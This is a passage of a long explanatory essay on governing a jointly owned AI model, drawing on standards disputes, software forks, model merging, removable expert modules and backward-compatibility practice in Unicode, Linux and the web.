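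Public messages give the timing of only a few cases. W3C posted an objection to the Privacy Principles on 12 September 2024, and Le Hégaret (2025) announced the ruling on 13 May, eight months later. An objection to a revised version took about a month because the same Council dealt with it. The Vision case took about three months under the short procedure. In *Streamline Council formation and provide safeguards*, Thibodeau called the time it took to start a Council a major source of dissatisfaction, which led to the stricter 90-day limit. Too few dated cases have followed to tell whether the limit has helped.

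### Formal and practical vetoes

If the university formally objected to the permissive medical version of the shared model, W3C's procedure would suit the dispute fairly well. The university would have to say what change would satisfy it, and staff could test that change before anyone ruled on it. If the panel still had to decide, its written reasons would help the developers of the next version, and the losing side could see whether the panel had understood its argument.

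The owners would need to change two parts of the procedure. On a Council of 20, two judges who work for the parties have 10% of the votes, but on a panel of five they would have 40%. A small panel should not let employees of either party vote, though it could still hear their evidence. The owners would also need a higher threshold for appeals than W3C's 5%, because 5% of ten members is half a member, so any single owner could force a vote of all ten.

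The panel would also have to rule before the release, because the owners couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded, just as W3C's Council can't unpublish a document. But an eight-month wait like the one over the Privacy Principles could leave the model out of date before anyone used it, so the owners would need to give the panel a deadline of a few weeks.

Even a quick and fair ruling might have little effect. If the panel sides with the university but 80% of the model's users reach it through the company's app, the company can keep running the old version, and the ruling changes the answers for only one user in five. The company then has a practical veto, though not a formal one, as does a member that supplies most of the computers. The companies with this kind of power wanted the standard in the EME dispute, so the ruling took effect easily, but they didn't want it in the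 DID dispute.

The owners could reduce the problem by asking every member that will run the model for the public or supply its computers to state in writing, before training starts, what would make it refuse a release. Mozilla's 2019 objection, made without supporting arguments, suggests that the others should follow up even a brief warning from a member they will depend on.

It would be reasonable to let any member refuse an approved release, as long as it publishes its reasons in the same detail that the panel must. Requiring every member to adopt the release would go too far, because a company that is legally responsible for its medical app should be able to refuse a model it considers unsafe.

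## What happens when members leave and build their own version?

A member that refuses a release can keep using the old version. If it also wants improvements, it has to make them itself or find others to help, and doing so starts a fork.

Open-source licences allow contributors to copy a project's code and continue without the company that runs it. This gives the company a reason to listen to them, even if nobody leaves. The threat only works if the contributors could maintain their own version and enough users would follow them.

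When a fork does happen, users bear much of the burden. They have to pick a version, and anyone who writes software for both has to test it twice. Volunteers also have two sets of faults to fix instead of one.

### Why some splits last

*Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) uses a simple game to explain why products stay incompatible even when compatibility would be valuable. Two groups each prefer their own version. A group gains b if it uses the version it prefers, and c if both groups use the same one. If both use one group's version, that group gets b + c and the other gets c. If each uses its own, both get b. For a market leader, c can be negative, because it can lose customers once rivals' products work with its own.

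| Situation | Condition | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Stable fork | One side wants compatibility and the other doesn't, but both care more about their own version | Each side goes its own way |
| Contested fork | One side wants compatibility and the other doesn't, and both care more about that than about their own version | One side keeps restoring compatibility and the other keeps breaking it |
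| Fragmentation | Both sides want one version but disagree about which | A compromise, or a standards war |
| Splintering | Many groups choose independently | The variety lasts until somebody organises a joint switch |

Suppose that, for both groups, going it alone is worth b = 2 and giving in is worth c = 5, so each would rather give in than split. But if they choose without an agreement, the game has an equilibrium in which each group sticks to its own version with probability (b + c)/2c, or 70%. Both then stick to their own versions 49% of the time, and each group can expect a gain of only 3.5. If b rises to 6, going it alone is worth more than giving in, and the split is likely to last.

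Modem makers split in 1997, when they sold two incompatible kinds of fast modem. A customer whose internet provider supported the other kind got only the old, slower speed. By October, just over half of providers had upgraded, but none of the large ones had. The makers then accepted a combined standard, and sales were strong once it was approved in September 1998.

AOL's instant messenger was a contested fork. Rivals kept finding ways to connect to it, and AOL kept blocking them. The dispute eased after US regulators attached conditions to AOL's merger with Time Warner in 2001.

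Forks can also help users. Programmers at Berkeley improved their own version of the Unix operating system when, in Simcoe and Watson's view, its owner AT&T had all but abandoned it. Simcoe and Watson chose their cases as illustrations, so we can't infer from these cases how often forks do good or harm.

### HTML and the browser makers

In June 2004, W3C held a workshop on web applications in San Jose. The browser makers Opera and Mozilla wanted to extend HTML gradually so that existing pages would keep working. W3C was working towards XHTML, a stricter successor in which a single syntax error could stop a page from loading. The participants voted 14 to 8 against the browser makers' proposal, according to W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*. Ian Hickson of Opera wrote afterwards that every browser maker present had favoured some version of the idea, but that the other members easily outnumbered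 them.

Two days later, Hickson and others launched the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group, or WHATWG, as The History of the Web's *when standards divide* recounts. In its *WHAT open mailing list announcement* (2004), the group promised to submit its results to a standards organisation, so it did not plan a permanent split.

W3C had the name and the votes, but the people who decided what browsers would do were in WHATWG. *HTML Standards Process Returning from the Grave*, from the WebKit browser project, describes how the developers of the major browsers had largely abandoned W3C's HTML group. In March 2007, W3C restarted its work on HTML and invited them back (W3C, 2007). The two bodies worked on HTML5 together for several years but parted again in 2012, because WHATWG wanted a "living standard" that its editors would update continuously, while W3C wanted numbered versions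 that stayed fixed. Web developers then had two competing definitions of HTML that did not always agree.

W3C and WHATWG settled their dispute on 28 May 2019 with an agreement that WHATWG develops HTML and W3C stops publishing its own versions (W3C, 2019). W3C's members can raise problems and propose changes in WHATWG's workspace, and W3C can endorse WHATWG's regular snapshots as its own standard. If they disagree and negotiation fails, W3C may publish a different version, but WHATWG may then end the agreement. Either side can leave with nine months' notice. Most of the other terms are non-binding statements of intent.

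W3C said that having two competing specifications was generally harmful to the community. One reader replied that W3C had surrendered its core specification to "a bunch of renegades".

Web developers are clearly better off with one text, but the reader had a point about power. People outside the browser companies have lost most of the benefit of a second approval, even though the agreement provides for one. W3C expected to endorse a new snapshot at least once a year, but the last endorsement in its *HTML publication history* dates from January 2021. In June 2024, W3C extended the HTML group's charter by six months so that the group could reconsider its scope (Jia, 2024, *HTML Working Group charter extended until 06 December 2024*). W3C's *HTML Working Group* page lists that charter as "active but expired".

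### io.js and Node.js

Node.js lets programmers run JavaScript, the language of web pages, on servers. The company Joyent owned the Node.js trademark and controlled the project's development. By late 2014, several main contributors were tired of one company having the final say and of slow releases. The last major version had come out in March 2013.

In December 2014 they started a fork called io.js and released its first version in January 2015. A technical committee with people from several companies ran it in public. New versions came out often and used a much newer JavaScript engine. Most existing packages worked on both projects, but some that relied on the engine's internals needed changes.

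Joyent responded quickly, announcing plans in February 2015 to move Node.js to an independent foundation that the Linux Foundation would host. The io.js committee voted in May to join, and the reunited project released Node.js 4.0 that September. It kept the well-known Node.js name and took most of its code and its open governance from io.js.

The fork lasted about nine months and gave the contributors almost everything they had asked for. Joyent had created an advisory board before the split, which suggests it already knew the contributors were unhappy, but it agreed to give up control only when it faced a working alternative.

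### OpenTofu and Valkey

Two more recent forks began after the software's owner changed its licence. Terraform is a program that sets up servers and other cloud services from a written description. In August 2023 its owner, HashiCorp, replaced its open-source licence with one that restricts companies from using Terraform in competing products. Some of those companies and other users copied the last open version, and the Linux Foundation took in the fork, OpenTofu, that September.

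Redis is a database that keeps data in memory for speed. The company behind it changed its licence in March 2024, largely because cloud providers were selling Redis as a service. Within about a week the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Several longtime Redis maintainers joined Valkey.

Both forks found serious users. In 2025, the investment company Fidelity described its large-scale move from Terraform to OpenTofu, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that looks after cloud software, accepted OpenTofu. Amazon charges less for its Valkey service than for its Redis service. Arch Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, replaced Redis with Valkey in its official software collection in April 2025. The forks have divided users, but Terraform and Redis are still widely used.

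Terraform and its fork, OpenTofu, are the clearest example of the problems divergence causes. Terraform keeps a state file that records what it has set up. OpenTofu added a way to encrypt that file, but Terraform can't read the encrypted version, so a team that uses the feature has to decrypt its files before it can switch back. OpenTofu had Terraform's code, but it still had to build its own registry of add-ons because HashiCorp restricted its public registry to Terraform users.

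### Why only some forks reunited

| Fork | Main complaint | Who could reuse the other side's later work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHATWG | W3C's plan to replace HTML | W3C could copy WHATWG's text | One text since 2019, under WHATWG's control |
| io.js | Joyent's control and slow releases | Both sides | Reunited within a year |
| OpenTofu | Terraform's new licence | Mainly HashiCorp | Still separate |
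| Valkey | Redis's new licence | Mainly Redis | Still separate |

Joyent could meet the io.js developers' main demand by giving up control, and doing so did not destroy its business. Both projects also used the same permissive licence, so programmers could combine the code without asking permission. W3C had less choice, because a specification that no browser follows is of little use.

HashiCorp and Redis changed their licences to protect their income, so going back would have meant giving up that protection. The new licences also made code sharing uneven. Redis can reuse Valkey's code under Valkey's licence, but Valkey can't copy Redis's new code without accepting Redis's terms.

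Redis partly reversed its decision in May 2025 by offering its database under the AGPL, a recognised open-source licence. Valkey's backers stayed with their own version. They had already spent a year building it, and a promise from one company would not have protected them from another change of licence. In Simcoe and Watson's terms, b had grown during the split, so an offer that might have prevented it in 2024 was not enough to end it.

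### The price of leaving a shared model

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but training the next version can be very expensive. Suppose ten members share a $1 billion training run at $100 million each, and then three of them leave. If each group then trains a new model of the same size, the two groups spend $2 billion in total, with the seven who stayed paying about $143 million each and the three who left paying about $333 million each.

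The split costs each remaining member an extra $43 million and each leaver an extra $233 million. The majority would therefore pay something to avoid it, but the leavers would be in a much weaker bargaining position. A single member with $1 billion and its own processors would have more bargaining power than they do. A few skilled and unhappy contributors can credibly threaten to split a code project, but the threat to split over a large model depends much more on money.

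If every member kept paying $100 million, the three that left would have $300 million, or 30% of the original budget. If they cut the number of weights and the amount of text by the same proportion, they could train a model about 55% as large on about 55% as much text, since 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.3. The seven that stayed could afford about 84% of each.

Members who leave may not need to start again, though. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) took a saved version of a 7-billion-weight model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and added the equivalent of 150 billion tokens of training, less than 4% more. Its average score rose from 43.1 to 52.8, mostly because it got better at mathematics and code, but the new model needed 2.5 times as much computing to run. So a fork could stay useful for some time on a small budget. Eventually its members would probably want a better tokenizer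 or a new design, and would then have to pay the full cost of training a new model.

A member that only dislikes the model's tone or refusals can change them by post-training its own copy, which is much cheaper than changing the tokenizer or the base data. A threat to leave is therefore most credible on issues where the owners least need to agree, and least credible on the tokenizer and the base data.

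### Why two versions are hard to recombine

When programmers reunite two versions of a program, they can compare the files line by line and keep the better parts of each. The obvious equivalent for a model is to average the weights:

W = (1 − a)W₁ + aW₂

W₁ and W₂ are the two versions, and a is the second version's share. When a is 0.5, each weight in the new model is the average of the corresponding weights in the two versions. The method works only if both versions have the same structure, and even then it may fail.

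A simple example is a model with a single weight, w, that multiplies its input by w² and should always output four times the input. If one copy learns w = 1.9 and another learns w = 2.1, they multiply by 3.61 and 4.41. Averaging their weights gives w = 2, which is exactly right. If the copies instead learn w = 2 and w = −2, both are perfect, because both squares are 4. But averaging their weights gives w = 0, so the combined model outputs 0 for every input.

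Large models have a similar problem with their billions of weights. Many different settings can produce equally good answers, but the settings in between may produce nonsense. Two copies can usually be averaged if they have trained only briefly since they separated, but averaging becomes riskier the longer they train on different data. In Tapestry's first runs, merging less often made the result worse, which is an early form of this problem.

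*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse failure. The team started with a model whose average score was 31.3 and trained separate copies for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. When the copies had only been post-trained, the model made by averaging them scored 36.9. When the copies had also gone through a stage of heavier training on specialised text, the averaged model scored 6.5 and barely worked.

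Averaging sometimes works better. Shi and colleagues averaged a public model with copies trained on mathematics, code and educational text. The merged model scored 39.6, slightly above the public model's 36.9 but below the 42.5 of the mathematics copy alone. Owners who hope to reunite after a split should test a merged model before promising anything.

They could also use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. The two models' weights don't have to match, but distillation is simpler if both groups kept the same tokenizer after the split. At the Tapestry workshop in Paris, Hector Liu described planned K2 models of several sizes that share a tokenizer for this sort of use, according to the AI Alliance. Distillation requires more training, and the new model may copy the old one's mistakes along with its skills.

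### Why subtraction doesn't remove a member's data

A member that leaves may also want to remove its data from the shared model. If it contributed a weight delta, the coordinator can subtract that delta, but the delta will already have affected later rounds of training.

A model with one weight shows what goes wrong. The weight starts at 0, and in each round one member's training moves it halfway to the value that best fits that member's data. That value is 10 for the first member, so the weight moves from 0 to 5, a delta of +5. It is 2 for the second member, so the weight then moves from 5 to 3.5, a delta of −1.5.

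If the first member now leaves, subtracting its +5 from 3.5 gives −1.5. Had it never taken part, the second member would have moved the weight from 0 to 1. The result is off by 2.5 because the second delta was partly a correction of the first. The subtraction also makes the model worse for the second member's data, since −1.5 is further from 2 than 3.5 is.

In a real model, thousands of steps and billions of weights interact like this, so exact removal still means retraining from an earlier version.

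### FlexOlmo's removable modules

FlexOlmo avoids this problem by keeping each owner's contribution in a separate part of the model. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which some layers contain several modules, called experts, and a small router selects which of them process each token. Each data owner trains one expert alone, whereas the developers of most such models train all the experts together.

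First, the developers train a public model on data that anyone may use, and give every owner a copy. An owner adds a second module beside the public one and trains it on private data. The public module and the layers that both modules share are frozen, so training can't change them. The owner also trains a short list of numbers that helps the router recognise text similar to the owner's data. The owner then sends back the module and the list but keeps the data.

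For each token, the combined model computes

y = p₀M₀(x) + p₁M₁(x) + … + pₙMₙ(x)

Here x is the model's current representation of the token, M₀ is the public module, M₁ to Mₙ are the owners' modules, and the p values are the shares the router assigns to the modules. The shares add up to 1, and most are zero because the model uses only a few modules at a time. If the public module has a share of 0.5, a news module 0.3 and a mathematics module 0.2, removing the news module raises the public module's share to about 0.71 and the mathematics module's to about 0.29, without any retraining.

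Removing an owner's module leaves none of that owner's data in the other modules, because no owner trained with another owner's module present. The mathematics module, for example, contains none of the newspaper's data. In Tapestry's design, by contrast, partners start each round from a base that already includes everyone's earlier deltas.

Training next to the frozen public module also helps the parts work together. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step in a smaller trial, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

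#### How well it works

Shi and colleagues began with a public model of 7 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens. They added seven modules for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts, each trained on 50 billion tokens. The combined model had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion of them for each token. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining separately trained models.

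In the smaller trial, the researchers also compared FlexOlmo with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the combined data. With the same amount of computing, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 and the ordinary model 46.3. With twice as much, the ordinary model trained on all the data and scored 51.5. Keeping the data apart therefore reduced performance, though fairly modestly.

The researchers then removed the news module. The model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks was largely unchanged. This is the most encouraging result for a consortium, because it suggests a newspaper could leave without ruining the model for a hospital.

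Shi and colleagues also tried to extract private text from the model. They gave it the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and had it continue each one ten times. It reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly. An ordinary model trained on the mathematics data reproduced 1.6%. A public model that had never trained on that data reproduced 0.1%, probably because some text is easy to predict. A module therefore leaks a little of its training data, and even a small fraction would be unacceptable for a collection of a million medical records. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend a training method with formal privacy guarantees.

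#### Where the guarantee stops

One laboratory built all the modules and only simulated the separate owners. The experiment shows that the method can work technically, but it didn't test whether rivals would build modules of similar quality or honestly report what data they used.

The guarantee covers only what stays inside a module. If an owner's text was also in the public model's training data, removing the module does not remove that text's influence. An optional final step tunes the router for all the modules together, using public text that resembles each owner's data. After a withdrawal, the remaining owners should repeat this step if they want to remove every trace, which takes little compute at 5 billion tokens.

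Size is another problem, because each new owner adds a module to every layer that contains modules. A consortium with fifty members would have to store a very large model, even if the model used only four modules at a time.

### Newer work on modules and withdrawal

FlexOlmo's recipe does not work well for post-training. Morrison and colleagues found that with the shared layers frozen, a tool-use module scored 20.3 on tool use, almost the same as with no training, while a version with some of those layers unfrozen scored 46.4. Their method, BAR, therefore unfreezes more of the shared layers at each stage and averages them at the end. The combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 they got by repeating both the late base training and the post-training on everything at once.

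BAR also makes it easier to replace one part. When the researchers swapped in a better code module, the code score rose 16.5 points, and no other category fell by more than half a point. Two owners could therefore maintain different subjects on different schedules.

But averaging the shared layers weakens the right to withdraw. If the safety module's owner leaves, the others can delete the module, but that doesn't undo its training's effect on the layers everybody uses. For a similar choice, *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping the old average of the shared layers after removing a module, unless the owners need perfect removal. If a member leaves for legal reasons, perfect removal may be the only acceptable option.

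When the developers of a BAR model upgrade the base model, they have to retrain every module. If a hospital left, the other members could keep its module in the current version with its permission, but they could not retrain it for the next one because only the hospital has the data. The hospital also could not use its module with the new base model without more training. Both sides would therefore have a reason to keep cooperating after the hospital formally left.

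In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) criticise designs like FlexOlmo's for making people sort the data into fixed subjects. Their model forms its own groups of experts during base training, because all the tokens in a document must use the same limited pool of experts. Keeping only a quarter of the experts for a given subject lowered performance by about one percentage point, compared with ten for an ordinary mixture of experts. That would help a member that wanted a small medical model, but it is less useful for withdrawal, because an expert trained on many owners' documents doesn't belong to any one owner.

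Removing a module also doesn't always remove the associated ability. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves dangerous knowledge into expert modules that developers can then delete. In one setting, deletion cut the score on a test of that knowledge from 81.8% to 62.9%, while the score on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.8 points. Guessing on a four-choice test gives 25%, so the model could still answer many of the dangerous questions.

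Researchers can guarantee exact removal in simpler systems, meaning that the result is the same as if the system had never been trained on the data. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (2026) provides this guarantee for a simple component on top of a fixed language encoder, but not for further training of a language model or for anything the encoder learned earlier. A consortium that expects withdrawals therefore has to plan for them before training starts, either by using separate modules or by saving versions to restart from.

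### What a departing member could take

The owners should agree on exit terms before anyone knows who will leave. If they release the finished weights to the public, any member who leaves will still have them, so the terms matter most for what the owners don't publish.

| Item | What a leaver could do with it | A reasonable term |
|---|---|---|
| Last weights | Run the current model and adapt it | A permanent licence to every version the member helped pay for |
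| Training recipe | Repeat or improve a run without rediscovering the settings | Open to all members throughout, with no duty to forget it |
| Earlier saved versions and optimizer state | Resume training from before the final stage | The same access for leavers and remaining members |
| Data | Train a new base from scratch | Shared data where the licence allows it, and a list of sources for the rest |
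| Name | Present its model as the official one | Stays with the consortium |

A group that wants to do a lot more training is better off starting from a checkpoint saved before the final stage of training, like the one Shi and colleagues used, than from the final weights. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of a run so that the model settles, which makes the final weights less useful for further development. Building Morrison and colleagues' best comparison model also required the original checkpoint and all the late-stage data.

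The optimizer state takes up more space than the weights. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two extra numbers for every weight, or about 560 gigabytes for 70 billion weights at four bytes per number. The storage is cheap, and the remaining members lose only some of their advantage by handing over a copy.

Data is harder to divide, because a publisher that let the consortium train on its archive may not have agreed to let three departing members do the same. Those members might get the complete training recipe and still have to replace a third of the text. Members should find out which licences would survive a split before they decide how much to rely on each source.

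The remaining members should make a separate promise about a departing member's data. They can realistically promise to leave it out of every training run that starts after the member gives notice, and to delete the member's module if there is one. They should not promise to remove the data's influence from the existing base model unless they have set aside money for retraining, and nobody can promise to remove it from copies that outsiders have downloaded.

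The name should stay with the legal body that owns it, even if most of the developers leave, as many of Redis's did. Members who leave could still truthfully say which model theirs is based on. The owners might also license a second mark for any model that passes compatibility tests. AT&T did something similar in the 1980s, when it let companies use the System V name for their versions of Unix only if they met its standards. The second mark would give forks a reason to stay compatible without forbidding them to change.

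An outright ban on competing models would be a mistake because it would remove the kind of pressure that made Joyent give up control. It could also create legal trouble. Simcoe and Watson note that European regulators fined Google heavily over Android licence terms that restricted forks.

The risk of generous terms is that a member could pay $100 million for one run, take everything in the table and leave just before the next bill. The other nine would then have to pay about $111 million each. A notice period like the nine months in the HTML agreement could help. If members had to give notice before the group set the budget for a run, the others could plan a smaller model or find a replacement. A member that missed the deadline would pay its share of that run and receive the result.

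## How do you change a shared product without breaking what depends on it?

A member that leaves can keep the old version indefinitely. The members that stay usually want the new one, but they have products and files built around the old one. Unicode handled this badly once, in 1996, and its strict stability promises are a reaction to that.

### The Korean mess

Korean writing groups its letters into syllable blocks, so 한 ("han") contains the letters for H, A and N. Unicode 1.0 gave numbers to 2,350 of these blocks, following a Korean national standard, and version 1.1 added 4,306 more. These 6,656 blocks still left out many possible syllables. They also formed three separate alphabetical runs, so software needed a table to find the letters inside each block (Whistler, 2015, *trying to understand the relationship between the Version 1 Hangul syllables*).

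A newer Korean standard had a complete set. Modern Korean has 19 initial consonants, 21 vowels and 28 possible endings (one of which is no ending at all), which makes 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 syllables. With all of them in alphabetical order, a program can calculate a syllable's number:

44,032 + (initial × 21 + vowel) × 28 + ending

Each letter's position counts from zero. In 한, H is in position 18, A in position 0 and the final N in position 4, so the number is 54,620, or D55C in hexadecimal.

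The complete set did not fit in the old space, so Unicode 2.0 gave every Korean syllable a new number and deleted the old ones. For example, 한 went from 3CA2 to D55C. Unicode later assigned most of the old numbers to rare Chinese characters, so a Korean file in the old encoding would now open as meaningless Chinese.

ISO's members approved the move in a ballot, and Unicode followed to keep the two standards identical. *UTF-8* (Yergeau, 2003) reports that the committees justified the move on the grounds that no major software and no significant amount of text used the old Korean numbers. But Whistler recalls that Oracle had to maintain separate database support for the old Korean numbers for a long time. The move probably did more good than harm, because Korean software has had a complete and orderly set of characters ever since. Still, it hurt companies that had adopted the standard early,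 and a standards body needs early adopters.

Critics called the episode the "Korean mess", and the committees pledged never to make such a change again. Yergeau explains that a pledge like this allows the label "UTF-8" to have no version number. An email or web page can carry this label to show how its text should be read. If new versions only add characters, an old program can read a newer text except for the characters it doesn't recognize. The program might reject the whole text if the label named a version.

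### Promises and permanent mistakes

The rule against renaming characters came from a different argument. In the early 1990s, French speakers and Scandinavians disagreed for more than two years about whether æ should officially be named a letter or a ligature (two joined letters). McGowan and Whistler (2005) recall that the dispute left bitter feelings and that the confusion over the name did not improve anyone's software. Both committees decided to record later complaints about published names but not act on them.

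The Unicode Consortium's 2000 draft, *Unicode policies on the stability of character encodings*, put the promises in writing. Unicode would not move, remove or rename a character, or change how characters break down into parts in a way that altered standardised text. The Consortium has since added more guarantees, and its *Unicode Technical Stability Policies* lists separate policies for sorting, script codes and locale data.

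These policies leave a lot of room for change. Unicode can still correct most of a character's properties, such as whether software should treat it as a letter or a digit. This is often necessary for a little-known script, because experts learn more about it once people start using it on computers. But the Unicode Consortium's *Stability Policy for the Unicode Standard* does not allow a correction to change what the character fundamentally is. For example, the sample picture of "A" can change, but not to a picture of "B".

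Unicode never alters a version after publishing it, so software makers who want no changes can stay on one version. When Unicode adds a new kind of property, it puts the data in a new file so that programs reading the old files keep working. These promises are not entirely permanent. According to McGowan in 2004, the technical committee could overturn an existing policy by a two-thirds vote.

Unicode therefore has to keep its errors, such as the punctuation mark whose official name will always end in "WHITE LENTICULAR BRAKCET". Freytag, McGowan and Whistler (2024) list dozens of faulty names and explain the remedy, a formal alias that programs can use alongside the original. The punctuation mark's alias spells "bracket" correctly. Two Lao letters were harder to correct because each had the other's name. Unicode could not swap the names, and neither could serve as an alias because both were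 already taken, so it gave each letter a new alias that differed from both names.

Unicode can deprecate a character that should never have existed, which means formally discouraging its use. The character keeps its number, so old text that contains it stays readable. These remedies work because the mistakes do little harm. A programmer may notice the misspelling "BRAKCET" in a character's name, but people reading a text never see it.

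### Linux and its users

The Linux kernel changes far more than Unicode does, with new code in every release. Torvalds's "first rule" for its developers is that they must not cause regressions. The kernel documentation's *Reporting regressions* defines a regression as a case where an application or practical use that ran fine on one version runs worse, significantly slower, or not at all on a newer version with a similar configuration.

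Torvalds started the rule about two decades ago because of laptops that failed to go to sleep or wake up properly. Developers would fix one machine and break another, and nobody could tell whether the kernel was getting better overall. He also wants people to install new versions without worrying, since people who stay on old versions miss the security fixes.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions* collects Linus Torvalds's rulings, which depend entirely on whether users notice a change. "Users are literally the _only_ thing that matters," he writes. Breaking a program is a regression even if it relied on a bug or on something the manual said not to use. But developers may change any behaviour that nobody depends on.

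In September 2019, just before a release, Torvalds removed a change that made the Linux kernel read from disks more efficiently. The kernel also used the timing of disk activity to produce random numbers, and with less activity, one user's computer waited for those numbers and never finished starting. The fault was in the random-number code, but Torvalds removed the disk change because the upgrade had stopped a computer from working.

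Developers have found ways to make changes without breaking this rule. For example, the kernel lists facts about each running process in a file that some programs read. A few of those facts no longer exist, and others turned out to leak private information. The kernel now prints zeroes in their places, so every later number stays in the position where the programs read it. When developers know that a new security feature will break a few rare programs, they can add it as an option that is off by default.

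The promise is also limited to what the kernel provides to other programs. Inside the kernel, developers can change how its parts connect whenever they like, but whoever makes a change must fix all the kernel code it breaks. Companies that keep their drivers outside the kernel don't get this help. In *The Linux Kernel Driver Interface*, Kroah-Hartman defends this arrangement and says he has programs from before version 1.0 that still ran on version 2.6.

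Regressions happen anyway, and developers usually remove the change first and think about it afterwards. They should fix a severe problem within two or three days of finding its cause, and most others within two or three weeks. Thorsten Leemhuis, a volunteer, tracks the reports with a program he wrote. He does this because people had broken the rule when nobody was watching.

Torvalds allows very few exceptions, such as a serious security hole that nobody can close without breaking something, or a regression discovered years later, when most people already rely on the new behaviour.

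### Web pages that nobody will update

Torvalds can remove a bad change himself, but nobody has that power over the whole web. Several companies make browsers, and many pages are no longer maintained. If a new browser can't display such a page, the page is effectively lost, and users blame the browser. This was largely why browser makers resisted XHTML in 2004.

The HTML standard sets different rules for web page authors and browsers on old features. For example, the "marquee" element, which makes text scroll across the page, dates from the 1990s. Authors must no longer use it, but the standard still specifies exactly how browsers should display it.

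Adding a feature can break existing websites. In 2018, the committee in charge of JavaScript wanted to add a function called "flatten", which turns a list of lists into a single list. Mozilla tried it in a test version of Firefox, and at least one website stopped working properly. The site used MooTools, a once-popular library that already had its own "flatten", so the committee named its function "flat" instead. Unicode avoids such collisions by controlling all its unused numbers, but JavaScript's committee can't do the same with names because any web page can invent one.

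Browser makers sometimes remove a feature, but they first measure how much it is used. As a rule of thumb, Chrome's developers consider use on 0.1% of page visits a lot, and even 0.001% not trivial. In July 2024, Chrome switched off mutation events, which told a page when its contents had changed but made pages slow. The standard had discouraged their use since 2011, and browsers offered a better replacement soon after. Websites that needed more time could register to keep the events for longer.

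### Four characters in domain names

The IETF had a harder problem with domain names, because it wanted to change the meaning of characters that people were already using. The domain name system was designed around the letters A to Z, digits and hyphens. In 2003, the IETF published a method for converting names in other scripts into these characters. It replaced some characters with simpler ones. For example, the German letter ß became "ss", so faß.de and fass.de led to the same website.

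This first method was tied to Unicode 3.2, so it could not handle any script that Unicode added later. The IETF's second method, known as IDNA2008 although it came out in 2010, calculates from a character's properties whether a name may contain it. It also treats four characters differently:

| Character | 2003 method | 2008 method |
|---|---|---|
| German ß | Becomes "ss" | A letter in its own right |
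| Greek ς, the form of S at the end of a word | Becomes the ordinary σ | A letter in its own right |
| Zero-width joiner, an invisible sign that some South Asian scripts need | Disappears | Allowed in certain positions |
| Zero-width non-joiner, an invisible sign that Persian needs | Disappears | Allowed in certain positions |

German, Greek, Sinhala and Persian speakers could now write some words correctly in domain names. But under the new method, faß.de became xn--fa-hia.de, a different address from fass.de, and the two could have different owners. The same link to a bank might lead to the bank in one browser and to a fraudster in another.

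In 2010, the Unicode Consortium published a compatibility method that let browsers accept the newer scripts while temporarily keeping the old treatment of the four characters. The organisations that sell domain names could use that time to protect existing owners. Germany's registry, for example, gave owners of names with "ss" a few weeks to claim the matching name with ß before anyone else could.

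The transition took much longer than a few weeks. Firefox and Safari adopted the new treatment years before Chrome, which changed in early 2023. The Unicode Consortium deprecated the transitional option that September, 13 years after introducing it. During those years, the same link could lead to different sites in different browsers, which was the problem the overlap was meant to prevent. Because the overlap had no common end date, each browser maker could wait for the others.

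A permitted change in one standard can also affect another, as happened with IDNA2008. Unicode 6.0 corrected the properties of one digit in New Tai Lue, a script from southern China. Under the IETF's formula, that correction turned the digit from an allowed character into a forbidden one. The IETF let the change stand because the digit was rarely used.

### The common method

All these bodies keep a small part of the product fixed and change the rest freely. Unicode fixes its characters' numbers, names and a few of their properties, and the Linux kernel fixes whatever running programs rely on. Where they can, the bodies add new features alongside the old ones, and they discourage an old feature long before removing it. Kernel developers, for example, must mark a documented interface as obsolete before deleting it, according to the Linux kernel documentation. When a change had to break something,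 the better-run transitions included a warning, a period when both versions worked, and a count of who still used the old one.

The method assumes that maintainers can change one part of the product and leave the rest alone, which model developers often can't do.

### What could a model's owners keep fixed?

| Part of the model | Who depends on it | How far the owners could keep it fixed |
|---|---|---|
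| Tokenizer | Makers of derivative models, and anyone who budgets by the token | Completely, until a new base model needs a better one |
| Input format | Every program that sends the model a request | Completely, if each version also trains on the old format |
| Weights file | Software that loads and runs the model | The layout can stay the same between versions, but the numbers can't |
| Documented behaviour | Products that rely on a published promise | Mostly, within limits that tests can check |
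| Undocumented behaviour | Anyone who has got used to it | Only by keeping the old version |

The tokenizer looks most like Unicode, since it also gives each item a number, but adding an ordinary token can change how it splits existing text. If "govern" and "ment" were separate tokens and the owners added "government", the model would receive one number it had not been trained on instead of two that it had. Owners can leave some numbers unused from the start, as Meta did with Llama 3, and later assign them to special markers that never occur in ordinary text.

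The input format uses special markers to separate the instructions from the user's message. Programs must place these markers exactly as they appeared in the model's training. An ordinary web service usually returns an error if a program sends the wrong format, but a model will answer anyway, perhaps a little worse, so the mistake can go unnoticed for months. The format is therefore worth freezing, and doing so has few drawbacks.

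A stable layout for the weights file lets companies run a new version on their existing software. It can also give makers of derivative models false confidence. Many of them train an adapter, a small set of corrections to the base model's weights. If a weight in the old base was 5 and the task needed 7, the adapter adds 2. If the same weight is 6 in the new base, the adapter will still load, but the result will be 8 instead of the 7 the task needed.

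Documented behaviour could include always answering in a requested data format, or refusing certain questions. Software around the model can guarantee the format by blocking any token that would break it. The owners can promise refusals only as a rate, such as refusing at least 99% of the questions in an agreed test.

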